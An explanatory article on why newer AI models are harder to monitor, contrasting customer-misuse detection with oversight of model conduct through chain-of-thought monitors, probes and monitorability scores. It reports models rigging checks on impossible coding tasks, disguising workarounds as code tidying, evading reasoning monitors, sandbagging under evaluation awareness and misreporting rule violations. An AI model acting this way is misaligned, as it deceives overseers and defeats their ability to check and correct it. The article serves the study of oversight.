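# Why newer AI models are harder to monitor for misuse

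## What providers can see, and two meanings of "harder to monitor"

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind sell access to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Business customers usually connect through an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send requests over the internet to a model on the provider's computers and receive its answers.

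The provider is therefore well placed to watch for misuse, meaning a person deliberately using a model to cause harm, such as by breaking into other people's computers. In usage monitoring, the provider reviews accounts, requests, answers and actions to find such people and stop them. In 2026 OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported that newer models are harder to observe than earlier ones. Whether misuse has also become harder to catch depends on what exactly has become harder to observe and how much providers relied on it.

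### One request, there and back

Suppose a programmer at a small accounting software firm asks a coding assistant to check the firm's login code for security flaws before Friday's release. The firm built the assistant on a provider's API.

The provider can see whose account the request came from. In its guide to API data, OpenAI lists account information, usage statistics, billing information and support requests among the records it holds. These records identify the firm, but not necessarily the programmer. A customer can attach a "safety identifier", a scrambled username or email address that lets OpenAI trace activity to one person without learning who it is. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends but does not require the identifier.

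The provider also receives the request itself, which contains the programmer's sentence, the firm's standing instructions to its assistant and any code the assistant attached. By default, OpenAI keeps requests and answers for up to 30 days in abuse-monitoring logs, though some customers have contracts that exclude their content.

Before it answers, the model works towards an answer or an action in written reasoning, also known as its chain of thought. According to OpenAI's guide to reasoning models, this can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The customer pays for the reasoning but cannot read it, because the API returns it only in opaque or encrypted form. The provider can see more. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it released in September, the company monitors all customer traffic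 in which Astra uses tools. That system parallels the one it uses internally, which covers whole runs, including the reasoning.

Tools are the remaining source of evidence. To check the login code, the model has to open files and perhaps run a test, which it cannot do by itself. It issues a tool call, a structured request that names the action. The firm's software carries out the action and sends back the result, and the model reasons again and issues the next call. A continuous stretch of this work is called an agent run. The provider sees every call the model proposes and every result the model receives, but may not see what else happened on the firm's machines. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a guide for developers, says that where an assistant can take sensitive security actions, the customer should review each proposed call before executing it.

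The full record of an agent run may not exist in any one place. In *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, Srikumar and Nguyen (2026) describe a bank that uses agents to take on new clients. The bank would have to log every model call, reasoning step, tool call and exchange between agents. Storing all of this soon becomes impractically expensive, and the data is split among several companies that do not share it.

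### From the classifier to the closed account

People cannot read this traffic in real time, so providers use monitors. A monitor is a program, usually another AI model, that reads a model's activity and flags what looks harmful. A classifier is a small, fast monitor that labels a request or an answer as allowed or suspect, often before the customer receives anything.

Monitoring usually starts with classifiers. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company sorts requests to GPT-5, a model from 2025, by level of risk. Some requests about computer security or biology also go through a further automated check. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* tells users that the answer is held until this check finishes, and that they may never see it if the check finds that the product cannot provide it safely.

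Srikumar and Nguyen cite Anthropic's finding that its real-time classifiers can raise the cost of running a model by over 20%. One way to reduce this cost is to screen first with a much cheaper check. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both now begin with activation probes, according to *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a digest of research papers. A probe is a tiny classifier that works on the model's internal numerical state instead of its text. Only the cases it flags go on to a more expensive monitor.

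Later review of stored activity can find things that an instant check cannot. One request to examine login code gives little reason for suspicion. Forty such requests from one account, each about a different company's website, give more, but a classifier that judges each request alone would miss the pattern. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI says of its own safeguards that harmful intentions often become clear only across several interactions. Its examples are people who probe the safeguards repeatedly, coordinate across accounts or disguise threats as routine research.

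Finally, the provider can act against the account. An organisation whose GPT-5 requests repeatedly reach the high-risk thresholds gets an error and a warning email. If it continues past a time limit, usually seven days, OpenAI ends its access to the model. For suspicious security work, OpenAI can suspend one programmer, after human review and warnings, if the accounting firm attached safety identifiers to its requests. Otherwise, the whole firm may lose access.

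A monitor's recall is the share of harmful cases it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags by mistake. Suppose 10,010 requests arrive in an hour and 10 of them are harmful. A monitor that flags 9 of the 10 has a recall of 90%. If it also flags 100 of the 10,000 harmless requests, its false-positive rate is only 1%, but 100 of the 109 flagged requests someone has to review are harmless. A more sensitive setting might catch the tenth harmful request but also flag 500 harmless ones, leaving reviewers with 510 requests to check. Srikumar and Nguyen note that analysts in corporate security centres already face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and that 71% of the staff suffer from burnout.

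Recall is also harder to measure. Reviewers look at what a monitor flagged, so they can find false alarms, but missed cases remain among the traffic that nobody examined. OpenAI has a partial remedy in a system it built to catch misbehaving models rather than misbehaving customers. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, which describes a company post of 29 October 2026, OpenAI tunes its first-stage probes to catch as much as possible, accepts the false alarms, and sends a random 5% of what the probes let through to the next stage anyway. In the example above, a sample of that size would have a one-in-twenty chance of including the harmful request that the monitor missed.

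### The user's purpose and the model's conduct

Better engineering would remove only some of these errors. The programmer's request is dual-use, meaning that the same knowledge or action serves both defence and attack. The firm needs a list of weak points in its login code to repair them, but an intruder could use the same list to break in. If the person asking had copied the code from a former employer, the request, the tool calls and the answer could all be identical. OpenAI names security and code review among the common uses of its reasoning models, and concedes that its checks may occasionally flag legitimate defensive work. It advises users whose answers it withholds to focus on a defensive outcome, such as finding and fixing a flaw. That may help an honest user explain the task, but a dishonest user can give the same explanation.

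To stop misuse, a provider has to learn what the user is trying to do. "Harder to monitor" can mean that this has become more difficult, or that the provider has more trouble telling what the model is doing and why. The second is mainly a concern about misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's or user's intentions without anyone having asked it to. At the accounting firm, misalignment would be an assistant that sets out to check the login code and deletes a customer database along the way. The programmer would then be a victim rather than someone suspected of misuse.

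OpenAI's API reflects the difference. A customer who sends suspicious security traffic receives an error code and may be suspended. Separate notices, which developers can look up through OpenAI's *Retrieve a safety alert*, warn the customer about "potentially unintended" data access, data transfer and destructive activity by the model.

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation that drew on three workshops and 87 papers, does not clearly separate the two problems. It lists poor understanding of user intent as a gap, and notes that Clio, Anthropic's tool for analysing usage, cannot definitively establish what a user intends. But it puts that gap under "human factors", next to research on user feedback. Misuse falls by definition under the report's security category, yet the only barrier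 it names as specific to that category is the difficulty of detecting deceptive behaviour by the AI system.

In research, "monitorability" concerns the model's conduct rather than the user's. It means how well a monitor can tell what a model is doing from the evidence the model leaves. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, uses the term in *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) for whatever makes an AI system easier or harder to monitor, and took up the subject to detect sabotage by AI systems. The main British study, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), is also about the model's conduct. Its summary, UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, names four places to look for evidence: a model's internal activations, its chain of thought, its external actions and its communication with other AI systems. It leaves out account records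 and customers' requests, which is sensible for a study of how to oversee AI systems, but a misuse team would start with those.

The evidence a provider holds bears on the two problems unequally:

| Evidence | What the user is trying to do | What the model is doing, and why |
|---|---|---|
| Account and payment details | Who pays, and whether the account has a history of warnings | Almost nothing |
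| Request and answer | The task as the user states it; a pattern, if the provider compares many requests | Whether the answer fits the task |
| Tool calls | Which systems and files the work touches | The actions the model proposes, including any outside the task |
| Written reasoning | The purpose as the model has understood it | The model's plan, so far as the model writes it down |

The two meanings are connected mainly through the model's written reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper with authors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and AISI among others, proposed that monitors read this reasoning for the model's own "intent to misbehave". But a model may also write down what it thinks the user's task is for. Suppose the person with the copied code mentioned the former employer thirty messages ago and has since asked only technical questions. The latest request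 looks like any other code review, but the reasoning might look different if the model brings up the earlier remark while deciding how to respond.

There is some evidence that reasoning gives monitors information that actions alone do not. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that, in its tests, monitors that read a model's reasoning outperformed monitors that saw only its actions, and that longer reasoning was typically easier to monitor. Those tests concerned misbehaviour by models, and reasoning is more indirect evidence of misuse by users. It contains only the model's guess about the user, and the model has little to base that guess on if the user reveals nothing.

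Most of what developers said in 2026 about declining visibility concerns the model's own conduct, specifically misalignment. For example, OpenAI's *Safety overview* reports that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, based largely on tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring. None of this evidence measures how often OpenAI fails to notice a harmful customer. The same overview reports an improvement that directly concerns misuse, describing Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model into answering requests it should refuse.

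The decline could still matter for misuse. A provider that detects harmful customers largely through the model's reasoning loses a lot of evidence when that reasoning becomes less informative, while one that relies on accounts, requests and tool calls may be little affected. To find out whether the result applies to misuse, someone would have to measure how many harmful users a provider's monitors catch with and without the reasoning, on both the older and newer models.

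## What developers and outside experts say, and the reasons they give

Developers have explained in some detail why models' written reasoning is becoming weaker evidence. Their explanations are easiest to follow alongside the reasons researchers gave in 2025 for considering it good evidence.

### Why models left notes

In the 2025 position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, about forty researchers recommended that developers invest in monitoring written reasoning alongside their existing safety methods. They warned that this source of evidence might be fragile and asked frontier developers to consider how their development decisions would affect it. Endorsers included Geoffrey Hinton, Ilya Sutskever and Samuel Bowman of Anthropic. The researchers wrote as individuals, so the recommendation did not bind their employers. The paper presents arguments about what might happen, not measurements.

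In the 2025 position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, co-first author Tomek Korbak, then at OpenAI, gave two reasons why such monitoring works. The main one was the design of the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer passes text through a fixed stack of layers, each of which does a small part of the computation, and produces one token at the end. If the stack has 100 layers and a problem takes 300 consecutive steps, the model cannot finish in one pass, so it has to write notes on its intermediate results and read them back in on later passes. The second reason was that models were bad at keeping information out of these notes, even when told to.

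He also listed four ways this could end. The notes could drift away from legible English. Developers could train on the reasoning itself, which would teach models to write reasoning that looks good. Training on other things could change the reasoning as a side effect. New designs could move the reasoning out of text and into the numbers inside the network, where people can't read it directly.

### What OpenAI reported from September to November 2026

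OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's tests and safeguards, reports that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to put incriminating information there. OpenAI based this on its own experiments and added a summary of AISI's. In a passage quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, OpenAI also warned that if future generations show similar declines, it expects that it would soon have "significantly reduced confidence" in detecting many forms of misaligned behaviour with its current monitoring systems.

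Three days after the release, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), wrote more generally in *An Alien Mind* that the company's ability to rely on monitoring written reasoning is "progressively diminishing". The decline matters a great deal to OpenAI because, he says, nobody has a satisfactory theory of how a model's training carries over to new situations. The company has to check by observation, so reading the reasoning has been its primary bet. The idea is to reward a model for its results and never for the reasoning that led to them, so that it has no direct incentive to hide anything there.

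The same idea explains why customers cannot read the reasoning they pay for. OpenAI has hidden it since o1-preview, an early reasoning model, mainly to protect it from pressure to make it presentable. According to Pachocki, a secondary purpose was to stop others from training their own models on it. The accounting firm in the earlier example therefore cannot check its assistant's reasoning for signs of misuse, and it cannot compensate if the provider becomes less able to monitor that reasoning.

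OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, published on 10 November 2026, uses two stand-ins for monitorability: how much a model can do without writing any reasoning, and how well it can control the reasoning it does write. Models can do more without written reasoning if they are better at predicting text after their initial training, and some changes of architecture have the same effect. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's successful attempts, and training on text generated by other models can both increase a model's control over its written reasoning. OpenAI calls both stand-ins imperfect, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent.

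This claim is more worrying than the one about Astra, because a single model's decline could be an accident of how its developer trained it. Better text prediction and more reinforcement learning are standard ways of making models more capable, so on this account ordinary progress causes the decline unless developers act to prevent it.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed a week later, dated 17 November. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews such documents on his blog thezvi, quotes its main findings. GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of written reasoning in some tests, and it shows more signs of recognising that it is being tested. Mowshowitz concludes that this kind of monitoring has, or will soon have, little value where it matters most. But he accepts that, for now, monitors with access to both reasoning and actions can catch particular attempts at sabotage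 or escape.

### AISI and Anthropic

AISI tested Astra before its release and reached a narrower conclusion than OpenAI. According to OpenAI, AISI found that Astra has capabilities that could let it evade monitoring. AISI did not test whether Astra succeeds in doing so, and it made no claim about the model's overall monitorability. It had little time and could not complete its tests of Astra as an agent, which is how a customer would use the model for long security tasks. AISI's result therefore supports OpenAI's account of the causes but does not independently confirm the decline.

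AISI had already asked the broader question in May 2026, in *Loss of Oversight*, for which Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts. Interviews can show which developments specialists expect, but not how much visibility anyone has lost. A provider that can no longer trust a model's written reasoning still has the other three kinds of evidence the study lists, which include the model's activations and actions.

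Anthropic was more reassuring about its own models. In its August 2026 Risk Report, it judged them unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. This does not contradict OpenAI, because it concerns different models and came out before Astra did. But the judgement is about what models could do in secret, and a model needs no covert capability to assist a customer who openly asks for help with a break-in.

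### Less writing for the same work

Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor mostly because it writes less. OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning is shorter, is more often empty or nearly empty, and often omits or weakens the evidence a monitor needs. When OpenAI compared reasoning of similar length from the two models, most of the gap closed, although Astra remained harder to read in a few test settings.

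OpenAI attributes this to a reduced "propensity and necessity" for writing the reasoning out. If Astra can write more but tends not to, OpenAI may be able to train it to do so again, but if it no longer needs to write, the main reason Korbak gave in 2025 has weakened. AISI's measure of the mathematics Astra can do without writing rose more than eightfold from its predecessor, which suggests that the need has fallen, though AISI notes that some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data. Pachocki also lists the reduced need among his three causes and attributes it to better initial training.

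OpenAI sees a limit to the danger because it found no sign that Astra can hide substantial reasoning inside innocent-looking text. A task that requires written reasoning should therefore still leave a trace, and the risk of evasion may be largely confined to tasks that need little written reasoning. But the number of such tasks grows as models learn to do more without writing.

The effect on misuse monitoring depends on the request. In the earlier case of the copied login code, written reasoning could help because the model might mention the remark about the former employer. If the model can find the flaw without writing out its reasoning, the monitor has only the request and the answer. Routine code review will probably be among the first tasks that models can do this way.

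### Better control over what is written

Controllability is how well a model can follow instructions about what its written reasoning contains. High controllability makes the reasoning weaker evidence, because the model may have left something out on purpose.

OpenAI quickly changed its mind about the risk of models controlling their own reasoning. An earlier OpenAI study found that reasoning models struggled to do this, even when told that someone was monitoring it, and concluded that the ability was unlikely to pose a major risk for the time being. Larger models had more control, but control fell with longer reasoning and with more training after the initial stage. Astra later followed instructions to control its reasoning 61% of the time when the reasoning was of moderate length, compared with 16% for its predecessor.

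The November study also seems to conflict with the earlier one, in which later training seemed to reduce control. OpenAI now says that reinforcement learning, a form of later training, can increase it. Both results could be true of different models or different kinds of training. Still, anyone who relied on the earlier finding would have expected further training to help, so such conclusions evidently need checking again with every new model.

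One of the three causes Pachocki gives is that AI is getting better at reasoning about its own reasoning and manipulating it. A critical commentary on LessWrong, *An alien mind Jakub Pachocki warns us*, objects that he does not say where this ability came from. It suggests that discussion of reasoning monitors is now widespread in the text that models learn from, and that changes in the training tasks may have contributed. These are plausible guesses, and OpenAI's finding about model-generated data is broadly consistent with them, but the commentary offers no measurements.

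Controllability bears more directly on misuse than the other reasons do, because the customer writes the instructions. In principle, a customer could ask a model to keep certain things out of its reasoning. But the provider receives that request too, and an instruction to hide something is itself suspicious. In its sabotage tests, by contrast, OpenAI removed the harmful instruction from the record before passing it to the monitor. That makes sense for simulating a model that acts on its own initiative, but a misuse team would look at that instruction first.

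### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. It makes a developer's tests less reliable, including tests of how well monitors work, but it does not hide a customer's activity.

OpenAI checks a model's written reasoning for signs that it recognises a test. The company counts cases in which the model reasons about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it, instead of only about the task. It separately flags cases in which the model acts on such thoughts in a way that undermines the meaning of the test. Six days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI revised the relevant section to stress that these measures cover only what the model writes down. This matters for a model that writes less than its predecessor, since a drop in such remarks could mean that the model recognises fewer tests or that it mentions fewer of them.

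For misuse, the danger is that a developer underestimates how much a model could help a criminal. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) treats evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance this way, discussing them in its chapter on misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. If a model recognises a test of weapons knowledge and does badly on purpose, its developer may decide that weaker safeguards are enough.

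Mowshowitz suspects that something like this happened with GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's own tests showed little progress in biology since GPT-6 Astra, whereas Sequitur Research, an outside evaluator, found large improvements. He infers that the model sensed that it was being tested and was less inclined to do well. But there are simpler explanations. The two organisations ran different tests, and SecureBio, another outside evaluator, found both gains and losses. OpenAI also says in the card for GPT-6 Astra that models trained to refuse some dual-use requests can appear less capable than they are, and it adjusts its results for this. Deliberate underperformance remains possible, but the mixed results are weak evidence for it.

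### Longer agent runs, and a reason nobody gives

Pachocki's remaining cause is a change in the work that models do. Early reasoning models mostly thought and then answered. Current models also use tools and exchange messages with people and other AI systems, and their reasoning is increasingly mixed with these activities. Developers have to supervise many of these exchanges in training, for example to make sure a model writes sensible messages to colleagues. The more the reasoning and the messages mix, the harder it is for OpenAI to keep its rule of never training on the reasoning.

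This differs from the common argument that agent runs have become too long and numerous for people to read. Srikumar and Nguyen make a version of that argument about the cost of storing and reviewing agents' activity. Pachocki does not make it in his essay, and OpenAI does not use it to explain Astra's decline. Remedies such as better automated monitors could help with a shortage of human readers, but they would not help much if the reasoning itself had become uninformative.

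Neither Pachocki's essay nor OpenAI's explanation of Astra's decline mentions that harmful work becomes harder to tell from legitimate work as models become more skilled at computer security. The closest statement is in the GPT-6.2 card, as quoted by Mowshowitz, where OpenAI warns that corrupted research contributions "may look like ordinary work". But that warning is about a model undermining OpenAI's own research, not about misuse by a customer.

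OpenAI discusses unclear intentions in the Astra card's coverage of self-harm and violence, where it says that a user's purpose can be highly ambiguous and that typically no single message reveals it. But it also reports progress on this problem. Astra handled such conversations better than earlier models, and OpenAI has a system that combines warning signs from several conversations. The argument that skilled cyber work is harder to judge may well be correct, but it needs evidence other than these statements.

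Pachocki expects the boundary between misuse and misalignment to blur eventually, because he thinks a very capable agent instructed to do harm is likely to go further than its operator intended. If he is right, a system built to catch misbehaving models would also catch some of the customers with the most harmful aims. This is a forecast, and he cites no case of it.

### The dispute over recurrent depth

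Shortly before Astra's release, the news outlet The Information reported that OpenAI had changed how the model works internally. According to a summary of the report in Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar* (2026), OpenAI developed Astra partly with a technique that makes the model more capable but also conceals its reasoning, including mistakes in it.

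An ordinary transformer sends data through its stack of layers once for each token it writes. The technique, called recurrent depth, sends the data through the same layers several times before the model writes anything. In the earlier example of 100 layers and a problem of 300 steps, four passes would give the model 400 steps, enough to solve the problem without writing any notes. This comes close to the last threat on Korbak's list, in which reasoning moves out of text and into the network.

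The report alarmed safety researchers, partly because it came less than a week after investigators published their findings on a break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control, led part of that investigation. According to Infobae, he wrote that the work would have been much harder without transcripts of the agents' reasoning. His remark shows that legible reasoning helps investigators after an incident, but not that recurrent depth had made Astra's reasoning less legible.

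Pachocki called The Information's report "confused". Infobae notes that he gave no details and did not deny that OpenAI had used greater depth. OpenAI says it makes limited use of the technique and did not intend the shorter reasoning.

Some critics came to agree with OpenAI in part. *An alien mind Jakub Pachocki warns us* says that the leak briefly made the situation look even more alarming than it is. It suggests that Pachocki responded quickly because he feared a race to the bottom. If competitors believed that OpenAI had gained its lead by giving up legible reasoning, they would have a reason to give it up too. But it also points out that his essay does not mention recurrent depth or other architectural changes, even to dismiss them.

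The published evidence does not settle the matter. In its November study, OpenAI found that some architectural changes help models reason without writing, so the critics are right that the effect exists, but it is unclear how much of it is present in Astra. Most of the gap closes when reasoning of equal length is compared. That result is consistent with OpenAI's position, but also with the critics', because a model that does more of its work inside its layers would also write less. The best test would be to compare two versions of the model that differ only in recurrent depth, which only OpenAI can do.

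A misuse team loses the same evidence today whichever side is right. The answer matters more for the next few years, because training may change a model's habit of writing briefly, but a company is unlikely to abandon an architecture that makes its models more capable.

### How much weight the statements deserve

Developers know more about this than anyone else. OpenAI can read Astra's full reasoning, while outsiders usually see only summaries. Even AISI, which had access before release, found that up to 80% of these summaries were missing in its longest simulated cyber attacks. Outsiders therefore depend on what the company chooses to publish and how it presents it. On 9 September, for example, OpenAI revised the card's section on evaluation awareness. It added examples of the reasoning and, "to reduce confusion", removed a chart comparing metrics. The changes may well have improved the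 card, but readers cannot judge that from the revised version alone.

OpenAI also has commercial reasons to accept shorter reasoning. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises better results with fewer output tokens, including 22% fewer than GPT-6 Astra on one test of professional work. At the listed price of $40 per million output tokens, a customer pays 80 cents for 20,000 tokens of reasoning. Customers would rather not pay for text they cannot read, and a competitor that keeps its models' reasoning long for monitoring would have to charge more or earn less.

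Companies also have an interest in warning about powerful models, since warnings can make them look responsible or make their products sound impressive. Key4biz's *Capo scienziato di OpenAI avverte*, an Italian commentary on Pachocki's essay, criticizes OpenAI for warning of a race it is helping to lead and presenting itself as the right company to solve the problem. Pachocki argues that the world will need powerful AI for defence, which OpenAI would want to supply. But he also writes that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He calls for shared safety requirements that outside auditors or governments could enforce, and these would constrain OpenAI too.

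On balance, OpenAI's admission of a decline deserves more trust than most corporate statements, because the company published it on the day it launched its flagship model, when it had strong reason to stress good news. Its explanations deserve somewhat less trust, especially where they concern choices the company made and has not fully described. The sources also share authors, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Korbak helped write both the 2025 position paper and the November study, and Pachocki is an author of both the study and the essay.

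### Better behaviour, or fewer signs of bad behaviour

Alongside the decline, OpenAI says that Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and harder to jailbreak, though one of these claims is stronger than the other.

To test alignment, OpenAI ran a simulation with more than 54,000 tasks from its own employees' coding work. Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor. Astra may misbehave half as often, but it could also receive fewer flags if it puts less incriminating information in its written reasoning, to the extent that the flags depend on that reasoning. OpenAI acknowledged part of this problem in its September revision, saying that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability and that readers should weigh it alongside the limits of monitoring.

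Some evidence counts against the gloomier reading. Monitors that saw only actions did better with Astra than with its predecessor, although in one test this was because Astra was worse at concealing what it had done. In OpenAI's tests, monitors that saw everything caught nearly all the sabotage when the company tuned them to that particular setting. Astra likely does behave better in ordinary work, but the halved number of flags probably overstates the improvement by an unknown amount.

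The jailbreak result is less open to this objection because OpenAI scored the model's answers to the attacker, and a harmful answer counts as harmful whatever the reasoning looks like. OpenAI tested Astra without the classifiers that protect it in normal use, and half of the prompts in the fixed tests came from an attacking model that was not used in Astra's training. Astra also did better than earlier models against attackers who adapted their approach over several turns. However, OpenAI devised or commissioned these attacks, and determined criminals may find others.

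A model that refuses a harmful request prevents the harm even if no monitor notices the attempt. OpenAI has also trained Astra to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk, but this safeguard depends on identifying those users first.

The improvement did not last through the autumn. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes from the GPT-6.2 card, OpenAI reports regressions in jailbreak resistance in both new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI responded by adjusting the point at which the models refuse high-risk requests, which Mowshowitz describes as a partial remedy.

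## Tests of how much a model's written reasoning reveals

OpenAI based its finding about Astra on tests its researchers introduced in 2025 in *Monitoring Monitorability*. In each test, one model performs a task and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first one did. The researchers then compare the monitor's answer with the truth, which they must learn from a source other than the first model's reasoning.

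A score from these tests depends on both the model being tested and the model monitoring it. For example, honest reasoning in French is useless to a monitor that can't read French, even if another monitor could understand all of it. The 2025 study mostly used GPT-5 Thinking as its monitor, while OpenAI used the newer GPT-5.6 Sol to judge Astra. Astra's scores can therefore be compared with its predecessor's, which GPT-5.6 Sol also judged, but not with those in the 2025 study.

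### How the testers know the truth

An intervention test changes one detail of a task and checks whether the model's behaviour changes with it. The simplest version adds a note to a multiple-choice question saying that a Stanford professor favours answer D. If the model then picks D much more often, the note must have influenced it, and the monitor should be able to find signs of that influence. Other versions are closer to real use. In one, the testers add a patient's own theory of what is wrong to the medical notes the model uses to make a diagnosis.

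Process tests use problems that have only a few known methods of solution. In one example, the model has to calculate how fast a muon, a short-lived particle, was moving if it travelled 1,000 metres before it decayed. Experts listed three valid methods, all of which require particular results from relativity. A model that answers correctly has almost certainly used one of these methods, and the monitor has to find it in the model's reasoning.

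An outcome-property test relies on a known fact about the result. For example, the testers set a programming task that no honest program can complete. The monitor has to determine whether the model rigged the checks, and the model must have done so if its program passes. Sabotage tests are also of this type. The testers ask the model to carry out a harmful side task, and a judge that knows about the request decides whether the model seriously tried.

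All these tests concern the model's conduct, but the intervention design could be adapted to misuse. In the earlier case of the copied login code, a tester could run the same conversation with and without the remark about the former employer, and check whether a monitor can tell from the reasoning that the remark changed the model's answer. The interventions in OpenAI's original suite cover other topics, such as diagnoses, moral judgements and bias towards users of a particular gender.

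### The score, with an example

The score combines two rates. The true positive rate (TPR) is another name for recall. The true negative rate (TNR) is the share of harmless cases that the monitor rightly leaves alone. OpenAI multiplies them:

g-mean² = TPR × TNR

Suppose a model attempts 200 impossible programming tasks. It rigs the checks in 40 and reports failure on the other 160. The monitor flags 32 of the 40 and wrongly flags 8 of the 160. Its TPR is 32/40, or 0.80, and its TNR is 152/160, or 0.95, so the score is 0.76. A monitor that flips a coin scores 0.25, and one that flags everything or nothing scores 0.

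Simple accuracy would not work as a measure of how good a monitor is. If a better-behaved model rigs the checks in only 2 of 200 tasks, a monitor that flags nothing is right on 99% of tasks but misses both cases of rigging.

The score also stays the same when misbehaviour becomes rarer, as long as the monitor still catches the same share of misbehaviour and wrongly flags the same share of harmless runs. Suppose the model now misbehaves in 20 of 1,000 runs. The same monitor flags 16 of those 20 and 49 of the 980 harmless runs, so it still scores 0.76, but only about a quarter of its flags are correct, compared with 80% before. The score is therefore suitable for comparing models that misbehave at different rates, but less useful to a misuse team, which looks for rare cases in mostly harmless traffic and has to spend time on every false alarm.

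Intervention tests need a more complicated version of the true positive rate (TPR), because nobody can tell which individual answers the note caused. If the model picks D in 20 of 100 runs without the note and in 80 of 100 runs with it, the note must have caused at least 60 of the 80 D answers. OpenAI gives a monitor a TPR of 1 if it attributes at least 60 answers to the note. If it attributes only 45, its TPR is 45/60, or 0.75.

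For the other half of the score, OpenAI calculates the TNR separately for runs with and without the note, multiplies the two rates and takes the square root. This stops easy successes in one group from hiding failures in the other. If the monitor is right about 16 of the 20 remaining runs with the note and 80 of the 100 without it, both rates are 0.8, so the final score is 0.75 × 0.8, or 0.6.

Process tests have no clear harmless cases, since a wrong answer may come from the right method with an arithmetic error. OpenAI sets the true negative rate (TNR) to 1 for these tests, so the score is the share of correct answers for which the monitor found the method.

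### More reasoning usually helps

The monitors' failures in the 2025 study fit its finding that longer reasoning is easier to monitor. In almost all the misbehaviour tests, the misses the researchers examined seemed to come from wrong labels. The exception was a group of tasks that lacked essential tools or information, where the model only had to claim that it had finished. Such a lie takes no planning, so the model probably didn't need to write about it.

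How much the reasoning adds also depends on the model. METR (2026) found that access to GPT-5's reasoning raised monitors' catch rates by more than 50 percentage points. The effect was much smaller for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. This may be because METR had only summaries of Sonnet's reasoning, but monitors also caught Sonnet very often without seeing any reasoning, which left less room for improvement.

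*Monitoring Monitorability* suggests two ways to get more evidence. A provider could replace a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons at length. This can give about the same ability and better monitorability, but it uses extra computing power, which the researchers call a "monitorability tax". The provider could also ask the model follow-up questions about what it did and give the monitor the reasoning behind the model's replies. This substantially improved the scores in many of the tests, although the researchers describe the result as preliminary.

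Simply asking the model to explain its behaviour works less well. In July 2026, AISI reported on models that broke the rules of its computer-security tests. When AISI asked, the models identified their violations and called them wrong less than half the time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). OpenAI's method does not need a confession, because the monitor reads the reasoning as well as the reply. The method would presumably be less useful with a model that also writes little when answering the follow-up question.

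In one test, however, a monitor missed more violations when it could read the model's reasoning, according to the Brazilian news article *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (Exame, 2026). AISI used GPT-6.2 Astra to look for violations by GPT-6 Astra in a security simulation. The monitor missed 19% of them when it received only the record of actions, and 51% when it also received the full reasoning.

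The reasoning may have contained plausible excuses that misled the monitor. AISI also warns that models from one family may share blind spots. It could not easily avoid that risk because OpenAI had temporarily asked it to process the full reasoning only with OpenAI's models. AISI says this restriction made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. OpenAI's system card gives neither the number of records nor a reason for the drop, so the result is weak evidence for a general rule, but it is a good reason for providers to test their monitors with and without the reasoning before assuming that more text is better.

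### Where Astra lost ground

OpenAI ran Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol through the suite at several levels of reasoning effort. Monitors did worse with Astra than with Sol at most reasoning lengths, even when they saw the full record. Astra's actions were more revealing, but not enough to make up for its less informative reasoning. This decline is more serious than the one seen with reasoning alone, because OpenAI uses the full record to monitor Astra.

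Shorter reasoning accounts for most of the decline, but the exceptions suggest a possible second problem. In the medical test, the patient's own theory changed Astra's diagnoses, but Astra's reasoning gave a seemingly independent medical argument for the same conclusion. Longer reasoning did not help the monitor much there, because it added more argument but didn't mention the patient's influence.

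In the impossible programming tasks, OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol tended to write explicitly that it was bypassing a constraint, while Astra often described the same sort of workaround as ordinary tidying of the code into modules. OpenAI does not think this is necessarily deliberate, but finds it consistent with an increase in motivated reasoning. None of these tests checked whether Astra describes a customer's questionable requests in equally bland terms. If it does, its reasoning will be less useful to a misuse monitor, even when there is plenty of it.

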